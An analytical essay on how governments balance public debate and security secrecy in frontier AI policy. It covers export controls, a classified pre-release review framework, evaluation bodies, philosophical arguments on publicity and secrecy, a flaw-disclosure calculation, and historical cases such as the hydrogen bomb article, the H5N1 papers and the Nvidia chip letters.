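# Public debate and security secrecy in government policy on frontier AI

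## What governments debate openly and what they keep secret about frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build such models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and governments have begun to test them, limit their export and ask to see them before release. Officials make some of this policy in public, publishing drafts and inviting comment. They make other parts in private, and outsiders learn of those through leaks or lawsuits, if at all. Some of the secrecy is sensible, because a government that learned how to break a widely used code would be reckless to publish the method. It is much less clear why a government should also keep secret the rules it uses to choose which models to examine.

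### The models and their double use

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Developers spend a great deal of money and computing power to produce them, but the result is a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access retains some control, because it can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its users can study, adapt and run it without permission, and they can also remove its safeguards. The release is permanent because nobody can recall the copies.

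Governments currently worry most about AI models' skill with software. For example, a model might read the code of a hospital's booking system and notice that an over-long entry will overwrite memory it should not touch. To show that the flaw is real, the model writes an entry that triggers it. The supplier needs that entry to write and test a repair, but a criminal who has it has much of what they need to break into any hospital that has not yet installed the repair. Because defenders and attackers search for flaws in the same way and differ only in the last step, a developer cannot simply leave out the dangerous half of the skill. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws without human help. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered a letter whose signatories expected more numerous and more complicated attacks as companies keep building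 models that are good at both. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares such models to lasers, sensors and avionics, which have civilian and military uses and which many countries already control under an export agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### How open deliberation and secrecy normally work

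Federal agencies in the United States usually make binding regulations through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule is final. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began this process in September 2024. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, BIS proposed technical thresholds above which developers of AI models and owners of computing clusters would have to report to the government. A company could read the proposal, work out whether it would have to report, and object.

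Agencies also publish drafts of non-binding guidance. On 24 November 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement body, released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, and "uplift" is the improvement in what people can do with its help. Congress holds hearings where officials and executives answer questions on the record.

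Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may also request federal records, subject to listed exemptions. The non-profit Protect Democracy sent such requests to four agencies in August 2026. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) states that an agency withholding part of a document must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. The group also asked for an index describing each withheld record and the grounds for withholding it. Agencies produce such indexes under a 1973 court decision, *Vaughn v. Rosen*.

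Governments keep information secret in several ways. The most formal is classification, which restricts information to cleared people because disclosure would damage national security. People who leak classified information can go to prison. Commercial confidentiality protects trade secrets and similar material that companies give the government. Under nondisclosure terms, someone who wants to see a model or a document agrees not to discuss it. These terms require no finding that disclosure would hurt anyone, so officials and companies can use them for information that is merely embarrassing.

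### Five things a government may withhold

Officials working on frontier AI may withhold a dangerous technique, a test result, the threshold that triggers a review, the names of those given access, or the text or legal basis of a rule. An argument that justifies withholding one of these can be a very poor argument for withholding another.

The case for secrecy is clearest for attack techniques, because an attacker who knows the method needs little or nothing else. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they are publishing neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery. The case for withholding such methods still depends on whether the attack would work on systems people use. In July Anthropic had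 published two other attacks, one on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a cut-down version of the common cipher AES, neither of which affected any system in operation.

A test result can show what a model can do without explaining how. On 1 December the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers three OpenAI models tested with their safeguards switched off in a simulated company network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. An accompanying post announced that the two Astra models had solved it. In contrast, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation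 (CAISI), to pause its public reports on models. Governments have good reasons to be cautious, since a result can steer criminals towards the most useful model, and too much detail about a test lets developers train for it. But those reasons apply in Britain too, and they are a better argument for cutting some details from reports than for publishing none.

The arguments for and against keeping the threshold secret are more evenly balanced. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, set up a voluntary review of certain models before release. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models have passed a classified threshold of cyber capability and are therefore "covered frontier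 models". If the NSA published its test tasks, a developer could train a model to fall just short on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities American analysts fear. But companies cannot plan for a threshold they don't know. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the order, describes the classified process as one "against which industry may assess their models", so at least some companies must learn something about it. BIS's 2024 thresholds did not raise this difficulty because they were amounts of computing power, which would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

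Keeping the names of trusted partners secret raises a different worry, favouritism. A trusted partner is an organisation given access to a covered frontier model before its general release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry did not know who the partners were. There are reasons for secrecy. The list could help someone trying to steal an unreleased model, and a small utility company on it might well ask not to be named. But early access is commercially valuable. A bank with access could search its own software for flaws weeks before its competitors, and without the names no outsider can check why companies and officials chose that bank. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was also unclear whether any foreign government would qualify; the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

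The case for secrecy is weakest for the text of a rule. The administration finished the framework for these reviews by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. The executive order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. Asked about this, an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Under the order, the framework should cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property protection. It applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly, according to people briefed on it who are cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Publishing these details would not have helped anyone attack a computer, and would have let outsiders point out the vague definitions.

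Defenders of the secrecy can reply that a voluntary arrangement is hardly a rule, that companies bargain more frankly in private, or that some passages may describe how the government protects the models it holds. The last argument has force, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asks the president to publish the framework, accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. But the government has withheld the entire seven-page document, partly under the FOIA exemption for classified material, according to an index dated 30 October that Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. Use of that exemption seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless someone has since classified part of the text.

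The legal basis is an even clearer case of information that could be published safely, since it is hard to imagine how citing a statute would enable an attack. In the order, Trump relies on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute that authorises the review. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) asserts that the process has no legal authority at all. That may be wrong, since a president needs little authority to invite companies to cooperate.

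The cryptographic method and the seven-page framework illustrate the difference between technical secrets and secret rules, on which most of the later disputes depend. A technical secret is information that would itself help someone cause harm, such as how to exploit a weakness. A secret rule is a standard, threshold or procedure that the government applies but the public cannot read. People can invoke national security for either. Keeping a technical secret deprives most citizens of nothing they could have used, but keeping a rule secret prevents them from telling whether it is sensible, whether officials follow it, or whether it treats rival companies alike. The NSA threshold involves both, since the test tasks are technical and the level at which review begins is a rule. Test results and partners' names are facts about how a policy is working, so they fit neither category, and the case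 for withholding them depends on the details.

### Who knows what

The companies know most about the models. They hold the weights, see an unreleased model's abilities before anyone else does, and decide what to announce. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that on 1 September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities. Some companies know more about policy than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the review framework, but Axios found that firms the White House had not invited to its August meetings still did not know what the framework contained.

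The NSA knows where the threshold lies. It also knows more from its intelligence work about what foreign attackers can do than the companies or the civilian agencies do. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies may decline to share their models early, but the order gives them no way to opt out of the NSA's part in the scheme.

The White House Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy, holds the framework and the papers behind it. It answered Protect Democracy's lawsuit on behalf of itself, BIS, the Treasury and the White House science office. Responsibility is spread widely. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, yet he heard from Amazon when it had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. An outsider would not have guessed his role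 from the published order alone.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knows who has applied to export what, and what it has told individual firms. An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. BIS can impose one by public rule or by sending a named company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and which other firms may never see. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), so export controls can restrict who uses a model as well as where it is sent. In June 2026, for example, the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on security grounds. PBS reported that Anthropic described those grounds as unspecified, and the Brennan Center (2026)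 called the ban "chaotic".

CAISI can compare models from several developers, which no single developer can do with its rivals' unreleased work. Its earlier agreements gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they made no provision for telling the public about the tests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The administration has also renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center has stopped publishing how particular models performed, but some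 of its other work still appears. It produced the November draft on uplift, and in October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks made in partnership with it, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports.

Congress can pass laws, control budgets and summon witnesses, and some of its members can hear classified briefings, but it has often had to rely on the newspapers. When Senator Ted Budd wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser on 30 June about CAISI's pause, he opened by citing "reports" of it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Congress also had to decide by 30 September whether to renew certain legal protections. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the government says it needs them for GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for software flaws. The public had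 not seen the terms on which companies take part.

Outside evaluators, meaning the firms, non-profits and academics who test models independently of the government, can usually publish their methods, but their access to models is limited. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rest "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies pick. That is too strong, given what the British institute publishes, but it is roughly true of most private testers. They see only the models a developer chooses to show them, and they cannot find out whether the dangers they test for are the ones that concern the NSA.

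## When disclosure helps and when it harms

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about government secrecy since the eighteenth century, mostly in relation to wars, treaties and spies. Computer scientists have argued separately, and much more recently, about whether to publish software flaws. Policy on frontier models draws on both debates, and people can easily apply an argument that works well for a dangerous technique to a rule without noticing.

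### Arguments for publicity

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. If an official has to hide a principle because everyone would resist it if they knew about it, that is a sign of injustice. Passing this test doesn't show that a principle is just, because, as Kant remarked, anyone with clearly superior power has no need to hide his plans.

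Kant's test allows some secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the operation, but that hardly makes it unjust. The police can still safely tell everyone that they sometimes carry out raids without warning. Similarly, a government could announce that it will keep secret any method of breaking a code until engineers have replaced the code, and few people would object.

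Kant's test is harder to apply to secret rules, because it can be read in two ways. In Kant's own examples, a principle fails if publishing it would defeat its purpose. On that reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the more power a ruler has, the more principles pass. The White House official who said in August that the government need not broadcast its unclassified review framework was in effect publishing a principle, roughly that officials may show their rules to whomever they like. Publishing that principle did not defeat its purpose. On the other reading, a principle passes only if a rational public would accept it, and the official's principle does much worse. But then the test does little to settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a rational public should accept.

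Jeremy Bentham opposed routine secrecy in parliaments because of its consequences. In the *Essay on Political Tactics* (1791), he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and thought it unfit to be the normal system of a government. He argued that members who know the public is watching have more reason to do their duty. He answered the objection that most people are too ignorant to judge by saying that hiding the evidence would keep them ignorant. Bruno, in *Vigilance and Confidence*, reads him as holding that trust and distrust go together, which makes sense if people can safely rely on officials they are able to check.

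Bentham allowed exceptions, for instance where publicity would help an enemy, but he expected most secrets to expire, because the harm from publishing eventually passes while the benefits of publicity continue. Sagar notes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that Bentham saw hardly any limit to how long a government might need secrets about defence and foreign relations. A software flaw fits the general rule well, because the secret loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fix. The NSA's threshold for reviewing models is closer to a defence secret, because it stays informative to foreign intelligence services for as long as the agency uses anything similar.

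Most modern writers accept that a democracy needs some secrets and ask how it can authorise them. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) argues that democracy itself creates the conflict, because citizens cannot hold officials to account without knowing what they do, yet some policies that citizens would choose cannot work if everyone knows about them. He concludes that a government may keep a particular secret, such as an undercover agent's name, if it decides in public to have secrets of that kind. An earlier book he wrote with Amy Gutmann gives fuller conditions. Officials may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, they must be open about hiding those details, and citizens must be able to review the details afterwards.

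The classified threshold meets this standard fairly well, at least until it is due for review, because Trump announced it publicly in his order. The framework meets it less well because officials chose to withhold it without any public process.

David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) distinguishes deep secrets from shallow ones. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials conceals its very existence, so that nobody else can check or influence what they do with it. It is shallow if ordinary citizens know that the government is keeping something from them and can roughly guess what. Most secrets fall in between, and Pozen measures their depth by how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. In one of his examples, a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister becomes a much shallower secret if even a handful of Justice Department lawyers are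 told, because lawyers are likely to object.

Pozen argues mainly that depth adds to the harms of secrecy without adding much to its benefits. Officials who want to speak frankly need only know that their words will stay private. The public knows that US Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and the discussions still seem to go well enough. But if outsiders don't know that officials are deciding something, those with useful knowledge won't come forward, and groupthink is more likely. Deep secrets may even be more likely to leak, because an unhappy insider has few people to complain to.

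He doubts that secret laws are often very deep secrets, since officials must at least show them to whoever enforces them. The review framework supports his view, since outsiders already know a good deal about it. The main complaint against the framework therefore can't be that its secrecy is deep. But citizens can't read the text, so they can't say which sentence is wrong. BIS's "is informed" letters to single companies are closer to deep secrets.

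### Arguments for secrecy

Secrecy can protect privacy and frank discussion, and Pozen adds that it sometimes takes few resources. For frontier AI, the most important argument for secrecy is that true information can help people do harm. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) sorts such harms by how the information leads to them. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to one item among many that were already public. Bostrom catalogues ways knowledge can cause harm but does not conclude that it usually does.

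Idea and attention hazards are a problem for Thompson and Pozen's proposal that governments admit their secrets exist. Suppose an agency announces that it has found a flaw in a widely used login system. Even without details, attackers learn where to look and that the search will succeed, which may be the hardest thing to find out. A vaguer announcement does less damage, but still does some. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic methods in December, yet every rival laboratory could learn from their announcement that a model could find such weaknesses. Pozen concedes that some policies need real obscurity. He imagines health officials who discover a new virus and say nothing for a while, because they don't yet know how it spreads and fear a panic. He worries that in such cases the people who keep the secret also decide what would count as a good outcome.

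There is also an argument for keeping some rules secret. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that some acts are right only if they stay rare, and that publicly approving them would make them common. He also thought this doctrine should be kept fairly secret. The first part of his view applies to ordinary administration. If a tax office never pursues debts under £20, it has good reason not to announce the figure, because many people would then leave smaller debts unpaid. The same reasoning supports hiding the exact tests in a model review, but not rules that officials would be glad to see everyone follow, such as how a reviewer must protect a company's trade secrets.

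Rahul Sagar argues that citizens cannot tell whether a government secret is justified. The answer depends on the harm that disclosure would do, and nobody can work out that harm in public without disclosing the secret. Citizens must therefore leave the judgment to the executive, the body they wanted to check, which Sagar compares to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Counting secrets does not help, because a government with millions of them may need them all. Giving the job to judges or a committee of lawmakers does not solve the problem, because citizens cannot watch them either. A committee majority from the president's party may collude with him, and one from the other party may leak or suppress information for its own advantage.

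In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar argues that lawmakers and judges often defer to the executive because they lack both the relevant information and the ability to judge what disclosure would do. He reluctantly falls back on leaks as a check on the executive. Manosevitz, reviewing the book for the CIA's journal, agrees that leakers uncover more than Congress or the courts but stresses that they are unelected and also badly placed to judge the harm from disclosure.

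Sagar also uses this reasoning against Gutmann and Thompson. Giving reasons for a secret can reveal part of it, and only the executive can say how much, so a reluctant government will offer reasons too general to be useful. As evidence, he cites the government's refusal for decades to publish the total budget of the American intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, had told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and soon lead to the details. But in 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, Congress ordered officials to publish an annual total. They have done so ever since while keeping most of the breakdown secret, so Colby had overstated the danger. This confirms Sagar's suspicion that executives exaggerate, but it also shows that lawmakers can sometimes overrule them without needing to understand every detail.

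His argument applies less well to secret rules, and he did not intend it to cover all of them, since he limited it to secrecy that protects intelligence and set aside secrecy in domestic policy. A judge who has never studied cryptography cannot tell whether a mathematical shortcut endangers the banks, but can tell whether a passage about confidentiality terms would help a thief. Much of the review framework is probably also material that a judge could assess without technical training.

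Some philosophers reject the idea that necessity can authorise secrecy. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Dorota Mokrosinska examines the view that accountability gives way once a threat is serious enough. She argues that a threat nobody foresaw when the threshold was set will eventually appear, and officials will argue for lowering it. If they can always lower the threshold, it does not limit secrecy. Her example is the British government's refusal to release cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The government used a veto meant for exceptional cases, and the Information Commissioner complained that requests of this sort would by definition always count as exceptional. Mokrosinska concludes that necessity never gives officials the authority to keep a secret, though they are vindicated if the community later has no reason to regret it.

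This seems too strong for ordinary technical secrets. A legislature can say in advance that officials may withhold working attack code until a repair is ready, and such a law doesn't suspend anyone's rights in an emergency. Her account better describes what happens when officials apply a security exemption to material its drafters never had in mind. *Secret Law* (2018), an article in the Georgetown Law Journal, accepts both that secret law threatens democratic accountability, liberty and the separation of powers, and that it serves practical security purposes. It then looks for the features that make one example odious and another harmless.

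### What software security adds

None of these writers offers a way to estimate whether publishing a particular technique will make people safer. Peter Swire tried to supply one in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He began with two slogans that cannot both be generally true: the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' "loose lips sink ships." He proposed asking separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers learn little from the publication of widely used code, because they can probe it anyway, while thousands of programmers may find and fix its mistakes. Publishing a battle plan tells the enemy a great deal, and very few readers on one's own side could improve it. Where disclosure would help both sides a lot, Swire suggested sharing the information with selected defenders.

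Swire also explained why obscurity usually works badly for software. A pit covered with leaves is a good defence against the first burglar but useless against the tenth, if burglars talk to one another and the owner cannot move the pit. In his terms, a hidden defence loses value as attacks become more frequent, as attackers learn more from each attack and share what they learn, and as defenders find it harder to change the defence between attacks. Someone who buys a program can attack a copy as often as they like without anybody noticing, so its weaknesses are unlikely to stay hidden.

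AI researchers borrowed a good deal from this debate, too readily in the view of Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Their paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), argues that publication favours defence if attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it, and if defenders have the resources to find a solution, a good solution exists, and it spreads to the people who need it. Software often meets these conditions because a company can write a patch and send it to millions of machines. A patch cannot fix some misuses of AI, such as a program that imitates a daughter's voice on the telephone, because the weakness is her father's habit of trusting her voice.

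Models that find software flaws have since complicated the comparison. Each flaw they find is an ordinary one that an engineer can repair, but publishing such a model's weights gives attackers a continuing supply of flaws. Defenders are better off only if they use the same model to find and repair flaws faster. Sensible rules for disclosing individual flaws therefore don't settle whether a developer should release the model.

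### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company learns of a flaw in its product. The numbers in this example are invented. If the company publishes the flaw at once, users are exposed for the 6 months it takes to repair. If it withholds the flaw, engineers work more slowly and the repair takes T = 18 months. Users are safe during that time unless attackers find the flaw themselves, which they do at a constant rate r per month.

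The chance that attackers have found it by month t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over the whole 18 months gives the expected number of months during which attackers know of the flaw and users remain unprotected:

expected exposure = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

| Rate r per month | Chance that attackers find it within 18 months | Expected exposure if withheld | Exposure if published |
|---|---|---|---|
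| 0.02 | 30% | 2.9 months | 6 months |
| 0.05 | 59% | 6.1 months | 6 months |
| 0.10 | 83% | 9.7 months | 6 months |

Withholding is better at the lowest rate and worse at the highest. The two policies break even just below r = 0.05, where attackers would need about 20 months on average to find the flaw. Withholding does as well as publishing there, even though attackers are more likely than not to find the flaw in time, because they may find it late and have only a month or two to use it.

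How long the quiet repair takes matters as much as the rate. If the company could finish in 9 months instead of 18, expected exposure at r = 0.10 would fall from 9.7 months to 3.1, and withholding would be clearly better. Better models help attackers search, which favors disclosure, but they also help engineers write repairs, which favors withholding. A disclosure policy designed for slower attackers may therefore be wrong now, even if it was right when it was written.

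The model leaves out a lot. It counts all months of exposure as equal, although every criminal can learn of a published flaw at once, while a privately discovered one may serve only one careful spy. It doesn't allow for users protecting themselves, for instance by switching the product off when they hear of the flaw. It assumes that the secret doesn't leak, that the company writes the repair even when nobody is pressing it to, and that everyone installs the repair on the day it appears. In practice, the repair often shows attackers where the flaw was. The largest omission for public policy may be the government's own interests, since an intelligence agency that learns of a flaw might prefer to use it, in which case T has no obvious end.

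Even a better version of the formula could not settle whether a rule should be secret. The formula compares two periods of danger, each ending when someone repairs the flaw. A review framework has no such repair to wait for, and a stranger who works out its contents puts nobody in danger, so there is no r to estimate. Keeping the framework secret reduces accountability, which the formula leaves out. A threshold that developers could game comes closest to an exception, but one would still need to know how much gaming publication would cause and how badly companies plan without knowing the threshold.

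### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had put the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, partly to show how little official secrecy protected and how much it hindered debate. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which it read as restricting information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it.

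Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. He believed the article could help a medium-sized country build such a bomb sooner, though he did not think it was a recipe and accepted that building one takes large resources. He weighed the serious damage to press freedom from wrongly stopping the article against the possibility that wrongly allowing it would contribute to a nuclear war. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

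The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine printed Morland's article in its November issue.

Warren's caution is defensible. No engineer can issue a fix for the hydrogen bomb, so publication creates a permanent exposure, and under the calculation even a short delay is worth something. If he made a mistake, it was about r. A journalist with no security clearance had worked out the main idea, a second amateur had done much the same, and five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs. The idea was leaking at a rate that a court could do little about. The obstacles for most countries were the engineering and the materials, neither of which Morland supplied. Nobody has shown that any country built a hydrogen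 bomb with the article's help, though this is weak evidence because weapons programmes don't disclose their sources.

The case also supports Sagar's point about overseers. Warren had to choose between physicists who disagreed about how much the article revealed. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances and could read secret court papers, but they were not free to discuss those papers with their clients. Still, the defendants knew which law the government was relying on and could argue in open court that it was too broad. Thompson could in principle accept this arrangement, in which the technique was secret but the rule was public.

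### The bird flu papers

Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported in 2011 that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed people in more than half of confirmed cases. The groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the details that would let others repeat the work.

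In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to remove a data hazard. It could no longer contain the idea hazard, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September and newspapers had reported them. Nobody managed to work out how to follow the board's advice and still give the list of mutations to laboratories monitoring bird flu, which wanted it so that they could recognise a dangerous strain in a market or on a farm. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories in which countries could have the list, and then trust all of them to keep it secret. Swire recommends this kind of selective sharing when information helps both sides, but no system for it existed.

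The board met again at the end of March 2012 with revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Members who changed their minds said that the new versions made it clearer that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many people had feared, that the benefits for surveillance looked more definite, and that redaction seemed unworkable. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result, and he was unimpressed by the members' classified security briefing. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send his manuscript to the journal. He applied under protest and got one in April. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

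The board had different manuscripts and better information the second time, so its reversal does not prove that the first advice was foolish. The 12–6 vote is perhaps more instructive. Sagar attributes much of the weakness of oversight to judges and lawmakers who cannot assess the harm, but the board's scientists and security specialists had read the papers closely and still disagreed. Their expertise did not remove the uncertainty about who might misuse the work, or how soon others would have repeated it. But because the board published its recommendations and reasons both times, outsiders who had never seen the list of mutations could argue about whether redaction was practical, and the board came to think it was not.

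## How export controls on chips and models are made with little public debate

The bird flu board published its advice and its reasons, but American officials who write export controls on computer chips and AI models don't have to. They can put a rule into force before anyone outside the government has read it, and a company that thinks the rule is foolish can seldom challenge it in court. The chip controls matter to AI policy because training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Limiting their sale can slow another country's AI developers.

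### From a draft to a binding rule

A new control usually starts with officials at BIS, the Defense Department or the White House who want to keep a technology from a rival country. BIS drafts a change to the Export Administration Regulations, the rulebook for items with both civilian and military uses. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy comment on the draft and can hold it up, and White House regulatory staff review the important ones. The president must notify one Senate committee and one House committee in advance and explain the purpose of the change. Most other people first see the text in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, sometimes on the day it takes effect.

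The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to give notice of new rules and take public comment, and it lets courts strike down agency decisions as arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control functions, including those of BIS, from both provisions (section 4821(a) in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*). The exemption does not cover penalties, so a company that BIS fines for breaking a rule still gets a hearing.

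The exemption is older than the 2018 Act. The National Academies observed that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute that shielded the Commerce Department from this kind of judicial review. But Congress also stated in the 1979 Act, reproduced in Justia's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, that it wanted export regulations issued in proposed form for public comment "to the extent practicable". Section 4821 has no such clause. The 2018 Act does require a comment period when the government identifies "emerging" technologies that need control. Even then, the Act, as published on GovInfo, allows interim controls, which the Commerce Department can impose just by informing a person that they need a licence.

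A company can still argue in court that BIS has violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers under the statute, but such cases are hard to win. When the textile manufacturer Changji Esquel sued over being put on a BIS blacklist, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that the company was unlikely to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. The government may also show the judge evidence that the company never sees. BIS (2020) adopted a rule for submitting classified information to a court privately, without the other side present.

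Once a control is in force, exporters apply to BIS for licences. BIS refers applications to the other three departments. Disagreements go to an interagency committee and can in principle reach the president. The public sees almost none of this, because the Act requires BIS to withhold licence applications and decisions unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees with jurisdiction can demand the information, but they may publish confidential material only after determining that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

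So officials can choose among instruments that differ a great deal in what outsiders learn:

| Instrument | When it takes effect | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | After comments and a final version | The draft, the comments and the agency's answers |
| Interim final rule | On publication, or on a date the rule sets | The text, and comments made after issue |
| "Is informed" letter | On receipt | Nothing, unless someone discloses it |
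| Licence decision | When BIS issues it | Usually nothing |

BIS often issues export controls as interim final rules. It can still correct mistakes that commenters point out, but by then companies have started to comply and officials have a finished policy to defend.

### Letters to Nvidia

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. The public found out because Nvidia told its investors in a filing, which WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) explained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could send such a letter where it saw an unacceptable risk of military use, but rarely did. Six weeks after the letter, BIS issued an interim final rule that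 set general technical limits for advanced chips, so in this case the letter served as a stopgap.

Nvidia then designed weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's filing (2025), the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia also warned of up to about $5.5 billion in charges for inventory and purchase commitments. The requirement covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, which made it harder for Nvidia to avoid the rule with a slightly different product.

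The government had a reasonable case for acting. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story published by Fidelity, quotes a group that believed Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of existing controls. But nobody outside the government could read BIS's own evidence, and the story noted that it was unclear whether the government would grant any licences. Chinese customers and American competitors had to infer the policy from a few sentences that Nvidia's lawyers had written for shareholders.

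Even those sentences appeared only because Nvidia's shares trade publicly and the losses were large enough to matter to investors. A private company that receives a letter might tell nobody. Such a letter is a rule addressed to one recipient, and it would be hard to call it a technical secret, since the recipient already knows how its own product works. The June 2026 ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also came in such a letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described the ban as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

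### Reasons for haste and secrecy

The best reason for acting without notice is that notice gives buyers time to stockpile. If a supplier can ship 40,000 chips a month to a country and the government announces a ban six months ahead, customers can buy 240,000 chips before it starts, and will probably pay extra to get more. Those chips will keep working for years. This worry is realistic. In October 2023 BIS published its tighter limits about a month before they were due to take effect, and within a week it told Nvidia that some of them applied at once.

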